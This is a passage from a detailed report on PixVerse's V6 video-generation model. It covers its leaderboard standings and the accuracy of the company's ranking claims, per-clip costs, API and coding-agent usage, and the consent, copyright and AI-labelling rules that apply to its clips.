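V6 ranked similarly in image-to-video comparisons. In August, it was 16th of 31 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with 1,065 points. V5.6 had 957, and Seedance 2.0, in first place, had 1,191. On 26 October, V6 was 14th of 23 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, with 1,024 points and a margin of 17.

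V6 did not get worse between August and October, although its rating fell by 41 points. The October board used Kling 3.0 Pro as its reference model instead of Seedance 1.5 pro. The gaps between V6 and the same five rivals show what happened:

| Opponent | V6's lead in August | Win rate | V6's lead in October | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | −126 | 33% | −97 | 36% |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | −19 | 47% | −18 | 47% |
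| Veo 3.1 | −19 | 47% | −4 | 49% |
| Kling 3.0 Pro (1080p) | −7 | 49% | +24 | 53% |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | +5 | 51% | +8 | 51% |

If anything, V6 did slightly better in October. The August board counted votes from users of the site, while the October board counted only votes from evaluators the company had screened. The two groups apparently judged V6 similarly, which makes both results more believable.

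By October, newer models had overtaken V6. MiniMax H3 led with 1,140 points, and six others were within 19 points of it, too close to rank. V6 should win about 34 per cent of votes against MiniMax H3. Six of those top seven models came out in July or later, but the board dates the other, Seedance 2.0, to March, like V6, so age alone does not explain the gap. Among the eleven models on the board released between January and April, V6 ranked fourth, behind Seedance 2.0, HappyHorse-1.0 and Veo 3.1.

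### The claim to second place

In its introduction to V6 for developers, PixVerse calls the model "ranked No.2 globally" and "the absolute best video model alongside seedance 2.0", without naming a leaderboard or a date. PixVerse's launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, gives V6 an Elo rating of 1,343 on Artificial Analysis on 2 April 2026 and calls it the "highest ranked model in the comparison".

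The AI video service Magic Hour copied the Artificial Analysis leaderboards four days later. Its *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) lists V6 second with 1,339 points, behind Seedance 2.0 with 1,356. Its *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) lists V6 fourth with 1,240 points, behind Seedance 2.0, SkyReels V4 and Kling 3.0 Pro. Both of PixVerse's claims almost certainly refer to image-to-video, because a few days of new votes could explain the difference between 1,343 and V6's image-to-video score, while its text-to-video score is about 100 points lower.

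Magic Hour's ratings also seem to be for silent video. Magic Hour does not say whether the clips had sound, but its ratings are close to those on Artificial Analysis's silent board. For text-to-video, Magic Hour's copy lists Seedance 2.0 at 1,274, while Artificial Analysis had it in June at 1,273 on the silent board and 1,211 on the one with sound. Kling 3.0 Pro had 1,241 in Magic Hour's copy, 1,250 on the silent board and 1,093 with sound. The image-to-video ratings are also close to those on the silent board.

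The claim to second place was probably true in early April for silent clips that start from a picture. V6 was 17 points behind Seedance 2.0 on that board, an expected win rate of 48 per cent, so "alongside" was a fair description. "Globally" was inaccurate, because V6 was fourth on the text-to-video board in the same week. The ranking PixVerse advertised also excluded sound, although the company promoted V6 as a model that generates sound with the picture.

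The Product Hunt wording is accurate but selective. PixVerse names Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro as rivals in the post but leaves out Seedance 2.0, which ranked above V6. When a commenter asked how V6 would avoid the usual disappointment after impressive demos, the team cited its 100 million users, its templates and its early work on diffusion transformers, but not the blind votes, which were its best evidence.

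V6 did not stay in second place. By June it had fallen out of the top five on the silent text-to-video board, and by August it had also fallen out of the top five for silent image-to-video, where fifth place required 1,325 points. PixVerse had also announced that V5.6 had reached second place on both Artificial Analysis boards, but on 6 April, ten weeks after its release, V5.6 was seventh for text-to-video and eighth for image-to-video. In that announcement, PixVerse described the rankings as covering physical accuracy and cost-efficiency, but the ratings come from viewers' overall preferences, and Artificial Analysis lists prices separately.

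Magic Hour's combined table can also mislead. It ranks V6 third for both kinds of video, based on each model's average standing in three arenas. Only one of them, Artificial Analysis, had a score for V6, so V6's "consensus" rank is based on that arena alone.

### A hint that the sound improved most

The silent boards are useful for another reason, since they show how much of V6's lead over V5.6 remains when viewers can't hear anything.

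| Board | V6 | V5.6 | Expected win rate for V6 over V5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, silent, 6 April | 1,240 | 1,228 | 52% |
| Image-to-video, silent, 6 April | 1,339 | 1,291 | 57% |
| Text-to-video, with sound, June | 1,066 | 947 | 66% |
| Image-to-video, with sound, August | 1,065 | 957 | 65% |

Viewers clearly preferred V6 to V5.5 when the videos had sound, but showed little preference on text prompts without sound. The simplest explanation is that PixVerse improved the sound more than the picture, which would fit V5.5's trouble with requested sounds.

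The comparison has weaknesses. The silent ratings date from about V6's first week, when it would have had few votes, and the boards may have used different prompts. A viewer who hears an unpleasant voice may also mark down a good picture, so a small difference in sound could produce a large difference in votes. Silent ratings for both models from the same months as the ratings with sound would give a firmer answer.

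### The leaders in December

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 2.1 of its leaderboards. It now counts only votes between models on a new list, and a few older models have dropped out. It is unclear whether V6 is still included or where it ranks. Kling 3.0 Pro is the reference model for text-to-video, so a new rating for V6 would not be comparable with its June rating of 1,066.

Arena, a separate site that also ranks models by votes, listed 51 text-to-video models and almost 984,000 votes on 1 December. Three versions of Google's Gemini Omni Flash led the ranking, the newest with 1,541 points, followed by Kling 4.0 with 1,505 (Arena, 2026). Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and Seedance 2.5 tied for fifth with 1,487. In Arena's image-to-video ranking, the newest Gemini Omni Flash was first with 1,510 points and Kling 4.0 was second with 1,498.

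No PixVerse model was in the top 15 for text-to-video, and V6 may never have been on Arena. In early March, before V6 existed, Arena listed one PixVerse model, in 15th place with 1,228 points. Magic Hour's April copy lists it as V5.6 and has no Arena score for V6. On 12 May, six weeks after V6 launched, Arena still had only one PixVerse entry, now 17th with 1,238 points. That entry was probably still V5.6, since its rating had barely moved while its votes had grown from about 2,300 to 21,000.

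### What a vote leaves out

Each vote records which video a viewer preferred, but not why. V6 may have beaten V5.6 because of a clearer voice, a steadier camera or nicer colours, and the rating combines all of these. The rating is also purely relative, so a model could have a 66 per cent win rate whether both models' videos were excellent or unusable.

Viewer preferences also can't replace measurements. HappyHorse-1.0 tied with Seedance 2.0 for first place among Artificial Analysis's voters in June, but it ranked fifth in Wei and colleagues' multi-shot test, four points behind Seedance 2.0. People can enjoy a clip without counting its shots or checking whether a window has moved, but those checks matter more than enjoyment to an advertiser whose product must look the same in every shot.

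Artificial Analysis's current rules call for ten-second videos, but V6 can generate 15 seconds at 1080p, which is one of PixVerse's main selling points. Under those rules, voters never see what V6 does in the last five seconds, when faces and rooms have had the most time to change. The clips are also all widescreen, so the votes are weak evidence of how well V6 makes vertical video for phones. The published settings don't mention a multi-shot option, so it is uncertain whether V6's multi-clip switch was on when Artificial Analysis generated its clips.

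The prompts and the voters affect the result too. Artificial Analysis writes prompts with several interacting subjects and large movements to separate the best models, and drops prompts that no longer do this. A model therefore gets little credit for pleasant, reliable results on simple requests. The company explains how it checks its evaluators but not how old they are, where they live or whether they work with video. It also acknowledges that its margins of error may be slightly too narrow, because it calculates them as if every vote were independent, even when one person casts many.

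The new boards could help address some of these objections. Artificial Analysis now also rates models on individual use cases and capabilities, once a category has enough votes. The capabilities include camera control, physics, text in the picture, dialogue with lip sync, and stories with several scenes, which together cover most of what PixVerse claimed for V6. A high rating for camera control would still be based on viewers' overall preferences, but the prompts would call for difficult camera moves and viewers would get hints to watch for them, so it would be much better evidence than the bee clip.

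### Separate ratings from students

*TREND-10K* avoids the problem of the single vote by collecting three scores per video. The project, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gathered 10,000 videos, mostly from YouTube and older research collections. The team generated 1,062 clips itself, using 11 models including V6.

The team recruited 180 students aged 20 to 25, discarded the work of 21 of them after quality checks, and obtained at least 15 ratings for every video. The students scored each video from 1 to 5 on three questions:

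| Question | What lowers or raises the score |
|---|---|
| Technical quality | Blur, noise, flicker and unstable shapes lower it |
| Aesthetic quality | Good composition, light, colour and rhythm raise it |
| Visible signs of AI | Drifting outlines, plastic-looking skin and impossible events raise it |

The instructions separate these questions. If someone in a video cuts a fruit in half and three pieces appear, the technical score should not drop as long as the picture stays stable, but the score for signs of AI may rise. A beautiful video can also look obviously artificial. An arena vote would not show these distinctions clearly.

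The students agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.68 for signs of AI, 0.62 for technical quality and 0.59 for aesthetic quality on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Technical and aesthetic scores mostly rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.815 across the collection. A single overall vote may therefore lose less information about these two qualities than one would expect.

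Neither the paper nor its supplement reports the per-model scores that would make the study valuable evidence on V6. The supplement breaks the scores down by annotator and by how artificial the videos looked.

Even with the individual scores, a ranking would have limits. The system sent each prompt to one randomly chosen provider, so V6 and its rivals received different prompts. An even split would leave about 97 clips per model, enough to reveal only a large difference. Many of the prompts were also deliberately easy, written under instructions to include one main subject, one or two continuous actions, few cuts and, preferably, no complete human body. The team added a harder set with fast motion, complicated contact between objects and professional camera angles. The students ignored the sound throughout, so their scores could not show whether V6 improved mainly in sound.

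The team plans to publish the collection. If the files keep the name of the model that made each clip, anyone could calculate V6's average for all three questions and compare it with the averages for Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1, which are also in the collection.

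## Price, access and use by coding agents

V6's price matters more to buyers because its rating is middling. Customers can use the model through a subscription on PixVerse's website, through PixVerse's API, or through another provider such as Cloudflare or WaveSpeed AI. PixVerse charges credits by the second, at a rate that depends on the resolution and whether the clip has sound.

### What a clip costs

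PixVerse lists these API rates for V6:

| Resolution | Credits per second, silent | Credits per second, with sound | 15 seconds with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | 5 | 7 | 105 |
| 540p | 7 | 9 | 135 |
| 720p | 9 | 12 | 180 |
| 1080p | 18 | 23 | 345 |

With sound, V6 costs less than V5.6 at every length and resolution. In PixVerse's price list, a five-second 1080p clip with sound costs 115 credits on V6 and 150 on V5.6. V6 costs more only for the same clip without sound, at 90 credits instead of 75. V5.5 added 30 credits for a clip with several shots, but the list shows no such surcharge for V6.

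PixVerse has published two exchange rates between credits and dollars. The longest 1080p clip with sound uses 345 credits, which is $1.53 at the launch rate of 45 credits for $0.20, or $1.73 at the API price list's rate of 200 credits to the dollar. The higher figure is safer for budgeting because it matches prices listed elsewhere. Cloudflare and WaveSpeed AI both charge $0.115 a second for this setting, and Artificial Analysis lists V6 at the same rate, $6.90 a minute.

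Some customers may pay more. The price list still has tables of API plans and credit packs that show how many videos each would buy with V3.5, a much older model. The $100 plan includes 15,000 credits, so the same clip would cost $2.30, or $3.45 at $10 for 1,000 credits. PixVerse may have changed these offers since, so developers should check the rate before they buy.

Website subscribers seem to pay about half the API price. *PixVerse API v2*, a guide from the unofficial provider useapi.net, lists V6 at 14 credits a second for 1080p with sound, on a $60 monthly plan with 15,000 credits. At that rate, a 15-second clip costs 210 credits, or $0.84. Subscribers can also halve the credits by using an off-peak mode, which the official API does not offer.

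All these figures are for a single attempt, or take. If a user keeps a share *k* of all takes, the average cost is

cost per usable clip = cost per take / *k*

If one take in three is usable, a usable 15-second clip costs $5.18 on average through the API, or $4.60 at the launch rate. One in three is an assumption, because PixVerse has not published a success rate. At that rate, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first six takes all fail (2/3 to the sixth power).

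The real share of usable clips depends heavily on the task and the software around the model. OpenAI reports that users of an advertising tool from Higgsfield, a platform that combines many AI models, now tend to need one or two attempts instead of five or six. At V6's API price, one or two attempts would cost at most $3.45, and five or six would cost at least $8.63. The report is an OpenAI customer story, so it probably shows the tool at its best.

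PixVerse advises users to draft at a low setting and move to 1080p once the prompt works. Three 360p drafts with sound and one final take at 1080p cost 660 credits, compared with 1,035 for three takes at 1080p. If the final version needs two takes, the total rises to 1,005 credits and the saving is only 30. This could easily happen, because a 1080p clip probably starts from a larger grid of noise than a 360p one, so the same seed may give a different result.

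### Whether V6 is still cheap

At launch, PixVerse compared V6 with its rivals on the price of one second of 720p video made from a picture. With sound, V6 cost $0.053, less than half of Kling 3.0's $0.116. Without sound, V6 cost $0.040 and Kling 3.0 cost $0.084. Prices for the other rivals ranged from $0.070 for Grok Imagine to $0.400 for Veo 3.1, with Seedance 2.0 at $0.087, but PixVerse did not specify whether these included sound.

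V6 was therefore the cheapest model on the list, even at the less favourable exchange rate, which raises its price to $0.060. PixVerse chose the rivals, however, and they included Sora, a product that OpenAI closed on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on the company's page *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

By late October, V6 had cheaper and better-rated competitors. The table shows a selection from Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board with sound.

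| Model | Price per minute | Viewers' rating compared with V6 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Max | $2.55 | Higher |
| Vidu Q3 Turbo | $3.90 | Lower |
| MiniMax H3 | $4.80 | Higher |
| MiniMax H3 Max | $5.76 | Higher |
| PixVerse V6 | $6.90 | – |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $7.20 | About the same |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | $9.12 | Higher |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | $10.08 | Lower |
| Wan 3.0 | $12.00 | Higher |
| Seedance 2.0 | $22.45 | Higher |
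| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | About the same |
| Seedance 2.5 | $34.12 | Higher |

V6 was the seventh cheapest of the 22 models with a listed price. Artificial Analysis describes its prices as the cost of 1080p video, but it labels the two cheapest high-rated models, FLUX 3 Max and MiniMax H3, as 720p and 768p. If their prices are for those resolutions, they should be compared with V6's 720p rate of $3.60 a minute. Of the two, only FLUX 3 Max is still cheaper at that rate. MiniMax H3's developer has also released the model's weights, so customers can run it on their own hardware.

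In November, the Chinese start-up Sand.ai undercut V6's 1080p price with a new model, MAGI-2, which costs 0.5 yuan a second, as 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) reported. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $4.30 a minute, more than a third less than V6. Sand.ai's product page, *Introducing MAGI-2*, lists a maximum length of 30 seconds with sound in a single pass. A 30-second clip costs about $2.15. V6 would need two generations, costing $3.45 in total, and the user would have to join them.

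MAGI-2 also reached first place on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board, according to 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026). Before the model's release, the outlet used it to generate a 30-second scene of an astronaut on a video call with a daughter on Earth. It found that the astronaut's suit and badge stayed the same throughout, as did a red sticker on the girl's forehead. Sand.ai plans to release the model's weights.

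界面 put MAGI-2's price at a tenth of Seedance 2.5's, while 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026) put it at less than a sixth. Artificial Analysis's price for Seedance 2.5 gives about an eighth. At any of these prices, PixVerse can no longer present V6 as the obvious choice for buyers who want good video at a low price.

V6 is still much cheaper per take than the most expensive models, but the labour of checking takes can cancel the saving. A 15-second clip costs $8.53 with Seedance 2.5 and $1.73 with V6. If Seedance always succeeds and V6 succeeds one time in three, V6 is still cheaper, at $5.18 per usable clip. But if an employee who earns $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each take, that adds $2.50 per take and brings the totals to about $12.70 for V6 and $11 for Seedance. A low price per second is therefore most valuable to users who need few retries or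 can check clips quickly.

### Requests through an API

PixVerse's API has a separate address for each mode, such as text/generate for a prompt alone and img/generate for a picture. The request sets the model to "v6", along with the length, resolution and other options. For image-to-video, the developer first uploads the picture and then refers to it by a number. The developer's program can check repeatedly whether the clip is ready or receive a notification from PixVerse.

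Cloudflare simplifies this to a single request containing the prompt, the settings and any input picture. The response contains a link to the finished video. Cloudflare also accepts a negative prompt, which describes what the clip should not contain. PixVerse's own table of V6 settings does not list this option. Cloudflare labels the model "zero data retention", but the links in its examples lead to a PixVerse server, so customers with confidential material may want to ask both companies what they keep and for how long.

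### What a coding agent sends and receives

PixVerse also has a command-line tool, which users control by typing commands. It suits coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model writes commands, runs them and reads the results. According to PixVerse's code repository, the tool uses the same account and credits as the website, so its users probably pay the subscriber price rather than the API price.

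A person has to set up the tool. According to PixVerse's guide, the user needs a paid subscription and a login, which they confirm in a browser and renew every 30 days. The user can also install PixVerse's "skills", which are instructions for the agent on which options each model accepts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the three-shot flask advertisement from the earlier example. The agent saves the prompt in a text file and sends this command, which combines options from PixVerse's guide:

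```
pixverse create video --prompt ./flask.txt --model v6 \
  --duration 15 --quality 1080p --aspect-ratio 16:9 \
  --audio --multi-shot --no-wait \
  --idempotency-key flask-take-1 --json
```

The first two lines set the prompt, model, length and picture. The third turns on sound and multiple shots, and tells the program not to wait for the video. The idempotency key identifies the request, so if the connection fails and the agent resends the command with the same key, PixVerse should not charge for a second video. The last option, --json, makes the program return labelled fields that software can read reliably.

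The answer includes a video number. If that number is 123456, the agent continues with:

```
pixverse task wait 123456 --json
pixverse asset download 123456 --dest ./takes/
```

The first of these commands waits until the clip is ready, and the second saves it. Every command also ends with an exit code, a number that tells the agent whether it worked:

| Code | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
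| 0 | Success | The agent reads the answer and continues |
| 1 | General error | The agent reads the error message and tries again |
| 2 | Timeout | The agent allows more time |
| 3 | Login expired | A person confirms a new login |
| 4 | Out of credits | A person decides whether to buy more |
| 5 | Generation failed | The agent changes the settings |
| 6 | Invalid option | The agent corrects the command |

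An exit code of zero means only that PixVerse produced a file. The code would still be zero if the heron were missing from the flask in the third shot. An agent can catch some of these faults by extracting and comparing frames or by transcribing the speech. It is likely to be less reliable at judging camera work, which vision-language models often get wrong. PixVerse recommends that a person check the pronunciation, the accuracy of the product and the right to use the clip commercially.

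A person should also decide how much the agent may spend. One option makes up to four versions from a single request, and an agent that retries freely can use up a subscription's credits. A full-length 1080p clip uses 210 credits, so a monthly allowance of 15,000 covers 71 clips. The user can limit spending by telling the agent how many clips it may make and at what resolution, and by having it check the balance first.

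### One prompt or an agent as director

In the flask example, the agent only passes on a prompt, but some users now have a language model plan the scenes, request many generations and edit the results.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate Blender, a program for building 3D scenes. 钛媒体's *Claude、GPT“跨界”做视频，Seedance们的护城河还牢吗？* describes a Higgsfield test that called for one unbroken shot through several rooms. Astra built the rooms from plain blocks, planned the characters' positions and the camera's route, and checked the route. Seedance 2.5 then turned the plan into finished video. The characters and rooms kept their places as the camera moved between rooms.

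If a text prompt asks for a left turn into the hall, the video model has to invent the hall. A Blender scene already contains the hall and keeps it in the same place when the camera returns. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) lists better use of "clay renders", plain grey previews of this kind, among the improvements in Seedance 2.5. Users can also reuse the scene with different characters or a different style without planning the camera again.

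Longer films benefit even more. In October, Higgsfield raised its maximum video length from one minute to ten after adding Astra, according to IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026). Higgsfield said Astra keeps characters, scenes and details consistent by using outside tools, including for 3D modelling. The company has used this method to make instructional videos longer than ten minutes for its YouTube channel.

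A ten-minute video needs a plan because its clips have to match, and V6 would need at least 40 of them. If each clip independently had a 95 per cent chance of matching the others, the chance that all 40 matched would be 13 per cent. If one take in three were kept, the 40 clips would cost about $207 through the API. Seedance 2.5 would need at least 20 clips for the same length, and they would cost $341 even if every take were usable.

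Using a model such as Astra to direct the video adds to the cost. Astra's API price is about $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) it reads and $50 per million it writes, according to 虎嗅's *GPT-6 Astra 全量上线* (2026). MindStudio describes a video with a talking presenter that Astra directed in about 50 minutes, at an estimated API cost of $60, which would pay for 34 full-length V6 takes at 1080p. Another creator's process for product films, which uses a Blender preview, a video model and editing software, took about two hours and cost 150 yuan (roughly $21), according to 钛媒体.

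A single prompt is therefore usually the better choice for a clip of up to 15 seconds with one main subject. It suits social media posts, short product shots and early versions of an idea, where a user can judge the result quickly and try again for a dollar or two. An agent with a 3D plan makes sense when the camera has to follow an exact route, when the same rooms and people appear in many shots, or when the film is several minutes long.

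An agent is also useful for making many similar videos, even if each one is short. OpenAI's *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra* gives the example of a business that wants 100 variations of a successful advertisement, perhaps for different countries. Writing the prompts by hand would be tedious, but someone still has to choose which clips to keep. If the business used V6 and kept one clip in three, it would generate 300 clips of 15 seconds each for about $518, and watching them all once would take 75 minutes.

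Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can make some videos without a video model by writing code that draws every frame. This works well for charts, moving text and simple explanatory animation. 钛媒体 mentions a product launch video that cost about $2 to make this way. Fixing a wrong number in a chart means changing one line of code, whereas V6 would have to regenerate the whole clip and might introduce a new mistake. Code is much worse at realistic people and natural motion, so those still need a video model such as V6.

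Video models may take over the planner's work. According to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), Sand.ai says MAGI-2 can plan shots, camera moves and action from a short synopsis, and the model accepts scripts of up to 20,000 characters with exact times for the cuts. PixVerse has moved in the same direction with a separate app, Ad Master, which it says makes an advertisement without a structured prompt for about $3, or $2 for subscribers.

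An agent such as Astra could also use V6 by giving it a Blender preview, since V6 has accepted reference videos since July. Nobody appears to have published a test of how closely V6 follows such a preview. A user could test this cheaply by giving V6 and Seedance 2.5 the same ten-second preview of a camera moving through two rooms, then comparing the camera's routes in the two results.

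## Likeness, copyright and labelling

Anyone who publishes a V6 clip faces three separate legal questions. Does the clip use a real person's face or voice, and has that person agreed? Does it imitate a protected character or work? Does someone have to tell viewers that a model generated it? The answers are independent of one another, as three versions of the flask advertisement show:

| Clip | Face or voice | Protected work | Telling viewers |
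|---|---|---|---|
| An invented flask beside an invented lake | Nobody recognizable | None, unless the heron copies someone's drawing | Depends on the country and how real it looks |
| The company's director, who agreed, praises the flask on a mountain the director never climbed | Permission given | None | Likely to be required, despite the permission |
| A famous cartoon character drinks from the flask | None, unless the voice imitates an actor's | Needs a licence | A label does not replace the licence |

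### Permission to use a face or voice

PixVerse's terms for API customers forbid impersonating state agencies and other organizations. They also forbid content that infringes other people's portrait rights, reputation or privacy, such as forgery by technical means. They don't mention voices, though the same clause also covers "other legal rights". China's Civil Code extends its rules on portraits to voices, but the terms apply the law of "the country where the platform is located" without naming the country. PixVerse's *Privacy Policy* names the company as AIVORA PTE. LTD., a form of company name used in Singapore.

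Separate terms apply to users of the website and app. The version of 7 May 2026 bans sexually explicit or suggestive content of other people without their consent and any content that sexualizes children, according to *PixVerse Blocked Your Prompt Again?*, a blog post by the reseller Atlas Cloud. PixVerse's *Community Guidelines* ban harassment and deliberate deception but have no specific rule on putting a real person into an ordinary scene. A fake clip of a colleague recommending a restaurant would therefore be covered only by the general rules, if at all.

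PixVerse has added ways to imitate a real person since it launched V6. V6 accepts videos of a person as references as well as pictures, and in July the company added voice cloning to its talking-avatar and lip-sync tools. The sample request in PixVerse's *Create Custom Voice* contains only a name and the number of an uploaded recording, with no statement that the speaker agreed. The API menu in *Text-to-Video*, which is from a newer version of the documentation, lists a "Verify Uploaded Audio" function, so PixVerse may check recordings in a separate step.

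Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person being edited and get their separate consent. PixVerse's API terms pass part of this task to its customers, who should remind their own users to respect portrait rights and personal information. The terms don't require anyone to submit proof of consent.

In its privacy policy, PixVerse promises to use facial data extracted from an uploaded photograph only to make the video, not to share it, and to delete it afterwards. This promise does not clearly cover the photograph itself. Under the same policy, users grant the company a perpetual licence to use what they upload and generate, in aggregated and anonymized form, for purposes that include training models. They can opt out "where such option is made available". People who appear in someone else's upload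 have not agreed to any of these terms.

### How PixVerse screens requests

PixVerse can stop a request before or after it generates the video. Atlas Cloud quotes an error message for prompts that contain "sensitive information" and describes similar errors for uploaded pictures and videos. PixVerse's *Text-to-video* lists status code 7 for finished clips that fail content moderation and states that the company refunds the credits automatically. PixVerse's *Common errors and Solutions* advises users who receive this code to look for prohibited content in the prompt and change it.

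The API terms describe both automated and manual review, but not how often a person looks at a clip. PixVerse does not explain in these documents whether it compares faces with a list of public figures, or pictures with a library of protected characters. It also gives no figures for how many requests it blocks or how many it blocks by mistake.

Screening works best when the problem is visible in the content, as with nudity or gore, but a photograph doesn't show whether its subject has consented to its use. The subject of a portrait and a stalker could upload the same file. A filter that rejects all recognizable celebrities still can't detect whether an unknown woman in a photograph has agreed to appear in an advertisement.

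Resellers may add their own checks. Picsart is a design platform that sells access to the model, and its guide *PixVerse V6* lists a content moderation setting that is on by default but can be switched off by developers. The setting appears to control Picsart's own check. If so, PixVerse's moderation would still apply.

### Protected characters and the Seedance 2.0 dispute

PixVerse bans copyright infringement in its community guidelines and API terms. It also warns API customers that generated content "cannot completely avoid the risk of intellectual property infringement". The risk is greatest when the user names or uploads a protected character, but a model can also produce one that the prompt doesn't name, possibly from a description like "a plumber with a red cap and a moustache".

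Copyright owners can object both to copying films to train a model and to producing clips that resemble those films. A filter on prompts and outputs addresses only the second objection. PixVerse has not disclosed V6's training data, so outsiders can't assess the first.

Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's competing model, drew objections over both likeness and copyright. After ByteDance launched it in China in February 2026, users spread clips of well-known film characters, and one widely shared video showed likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, accused ByteDance of using copyrighted works on a massive scale without meaningful safeguards. Disney sent a letter demanding that ByteDance stop, alleging that it had in effect supplied the model with a pirated library of characters from Star Wars, Marvel and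 other Disney properties. Paramount and other studios sent similar demands.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also objected, mainly to the use of performers' faces and voices. This complaint concerned likeness, so a studio licence would not necessarily settle it. The rooftop fight raised the problem without using a character from any film.

ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized use of protected works and likenesses. It did not concede that its training was unlawful. In March it reportedly delayed the international launch of Seedance 2.0, and it later released the model gradually through its editing app CapCut, with restrictions on real faces and protected characters.

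The model is still on sale. Atlas Cloud advertises a discount on it, and PixVerse's platform offers the later Seedance 2.5. No court appears to have ruled on the studios' claims about Seedance, so the letters show only the studios' view of the law. The threat of a lawsuit is credible, however, because Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued another Chinese developer, MiniMax, over its Hailuo video service in September 2025.

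### Who owns the clip

Under the API terms, the rights to a generated video belong to the user, alone or together with "relevant authorized parties", but PixVerse may use the video for promotion and to improve its technology. The terms are contradictory on commercial use. Clause 1.4 forbids using the API for "any commercial profit-making activities" without written authorization, and gives advertising without legal authorization as an example. Under clause 5.3, commercial use of generated content "is not restricted". PixVerse may have meant clause 1.4 to stop people from reselling the service, but the wording is broader.

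The consumer terms are stricter. *Can you monetize PixVerse's free tier?* (Amjid, 2026) quotes a passage that limits outputs to non-commercial use unless the user obtains separate authorization or a licence from "the relevant rights holders". Amjid found no clause that grants this licence to paying subscribers, so the article's recommendation of the $10 monthly plan as enough for commercial use is unreliable.

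According to PixVerse's own review of V6, whether a clip can be used for marketing depends on the user's plan, materials and compliance with the current terms. This leaves permission for marketing use unclear, which is awkward because the model's launch example was a product advertisement. A company that plans to broadcast a V6 clip should first ask PixVerse for written permission.

A contract that gives the user "ownership" of a video can't create a copyright where the law provides none. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. If a company made a video of a heron on a lake, it might own the copyright in the script, the edit and a heron it drew itself, but be unable to stop a competitor from copying the lake the model generated.

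The customer bears most of the financial risk. If a customer's clip infringes someone's rights, the API terms require the customer to compensate PixVerse for any resulting loss, and they set no limit on the amount. PixVerse caps its own liability at the fees the customer paid in the past 12 months. The business in the earlier example, which bought 300 clips for $518 and nothing else that year, could recover at most $518 from PixVerse.

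### Whether V6 marks its clips

Amjid reports that PixVerse puts its logo in the corner of videos from free accounts and removes it for subscribers. The logo doesn't necessarily tell viewers that a model made the video, because someone who doesn't know the company could mistake it for the logo of a television channel or an editing app.

Picsart's guide lists a PixVerse setting that adds the words "AI generated" to the picture. It is off by default and works only with V5 and earlier models. PixVerse's own list of settings for V6 has no such option.

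Hidden information can be a provenance record, which is data in the file about which tool made it and when. In the widely used C2PA standard, the record includes a digital signature and a hash, which is a number calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the video without updating the record, the hash no longer matches, and only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature. But anyone can delete the record, and many websites remove such data when they compress an uploaded video.

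An invisible watermark is harder to lose. The generator makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound in a pattern that a matching detector can find, often even after compression. Cropping, heavy editing or re-recording the screen may still destroy it. A clip with neither a record nor a detectable watermark may have come from a camera or from a model that adds no marks, or someone may have removed them.

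PixVerse's V6 settings and API guides mention neither provenance records nor invisible watermarks, and its changelog through 24 September 2026 has no entry about marking videos. V6 might still add hidden marks automatically, since that would not require a setting for developers. A customer can check for a provenance record by opening a downloaded clip in a metadata reader, but could not detect an invisible watermark without PixVerse's detector.

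The API terms forbid customers to alter or delete identifiers that show content is "AI-generated". According to the terms, these identifiers are in the API response that comes with each video. The sample responses in PixVerse's text-to-video guide include the prompt, seed, size and download link, but no such identifier. Even if actual responses contain one, it would reach the customer's software, not viewers. Another clause requires customers to keep any platform-mandated mark in the video itself, but it doesn't specify a mark.

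### China's labelling rules

China's rules on labelling generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require a clear notice on a realistic video's opening frame and near the player. The file's metadata must also state that the content is generated, identify the provider, and give the content a reference number. The rules encourage invisible watermarks but don't require them.

A national standard requires the notice on the opening frame to last at least two seconds. Its letters must be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shorter side, which is 54 pixels on a 1080p clip.

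A provider may supply a video without the visible notice if the user asks for one. The provider must then tell the user about their duty to label the video, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Users who post generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge the labels. Platforms that publish videos must check the metadata and, if they find a generated-content label, add their own notice. If the label is missing but the platform detects signs of generation, it must mark the video as suspected generated content.

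These duties clearly matter for 拍我AI, the company's app for China. They are less likely to bind the international PixVerse service directly, because the rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A foreign customer who posts a V6 clip on a Chinese platform would still be subject to that platform's checks.

### The EU's transparency duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider, here the company that offers the system under its name, to mark generated video and sound in a form that software can read and detect. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. A logo in the corner would not be enough, nor would a note that appears in the API response but not in the file.

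The user's main duty under the Act is to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as generated or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The user must do this clearly, no later than when a viewer first sees the deepfake. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

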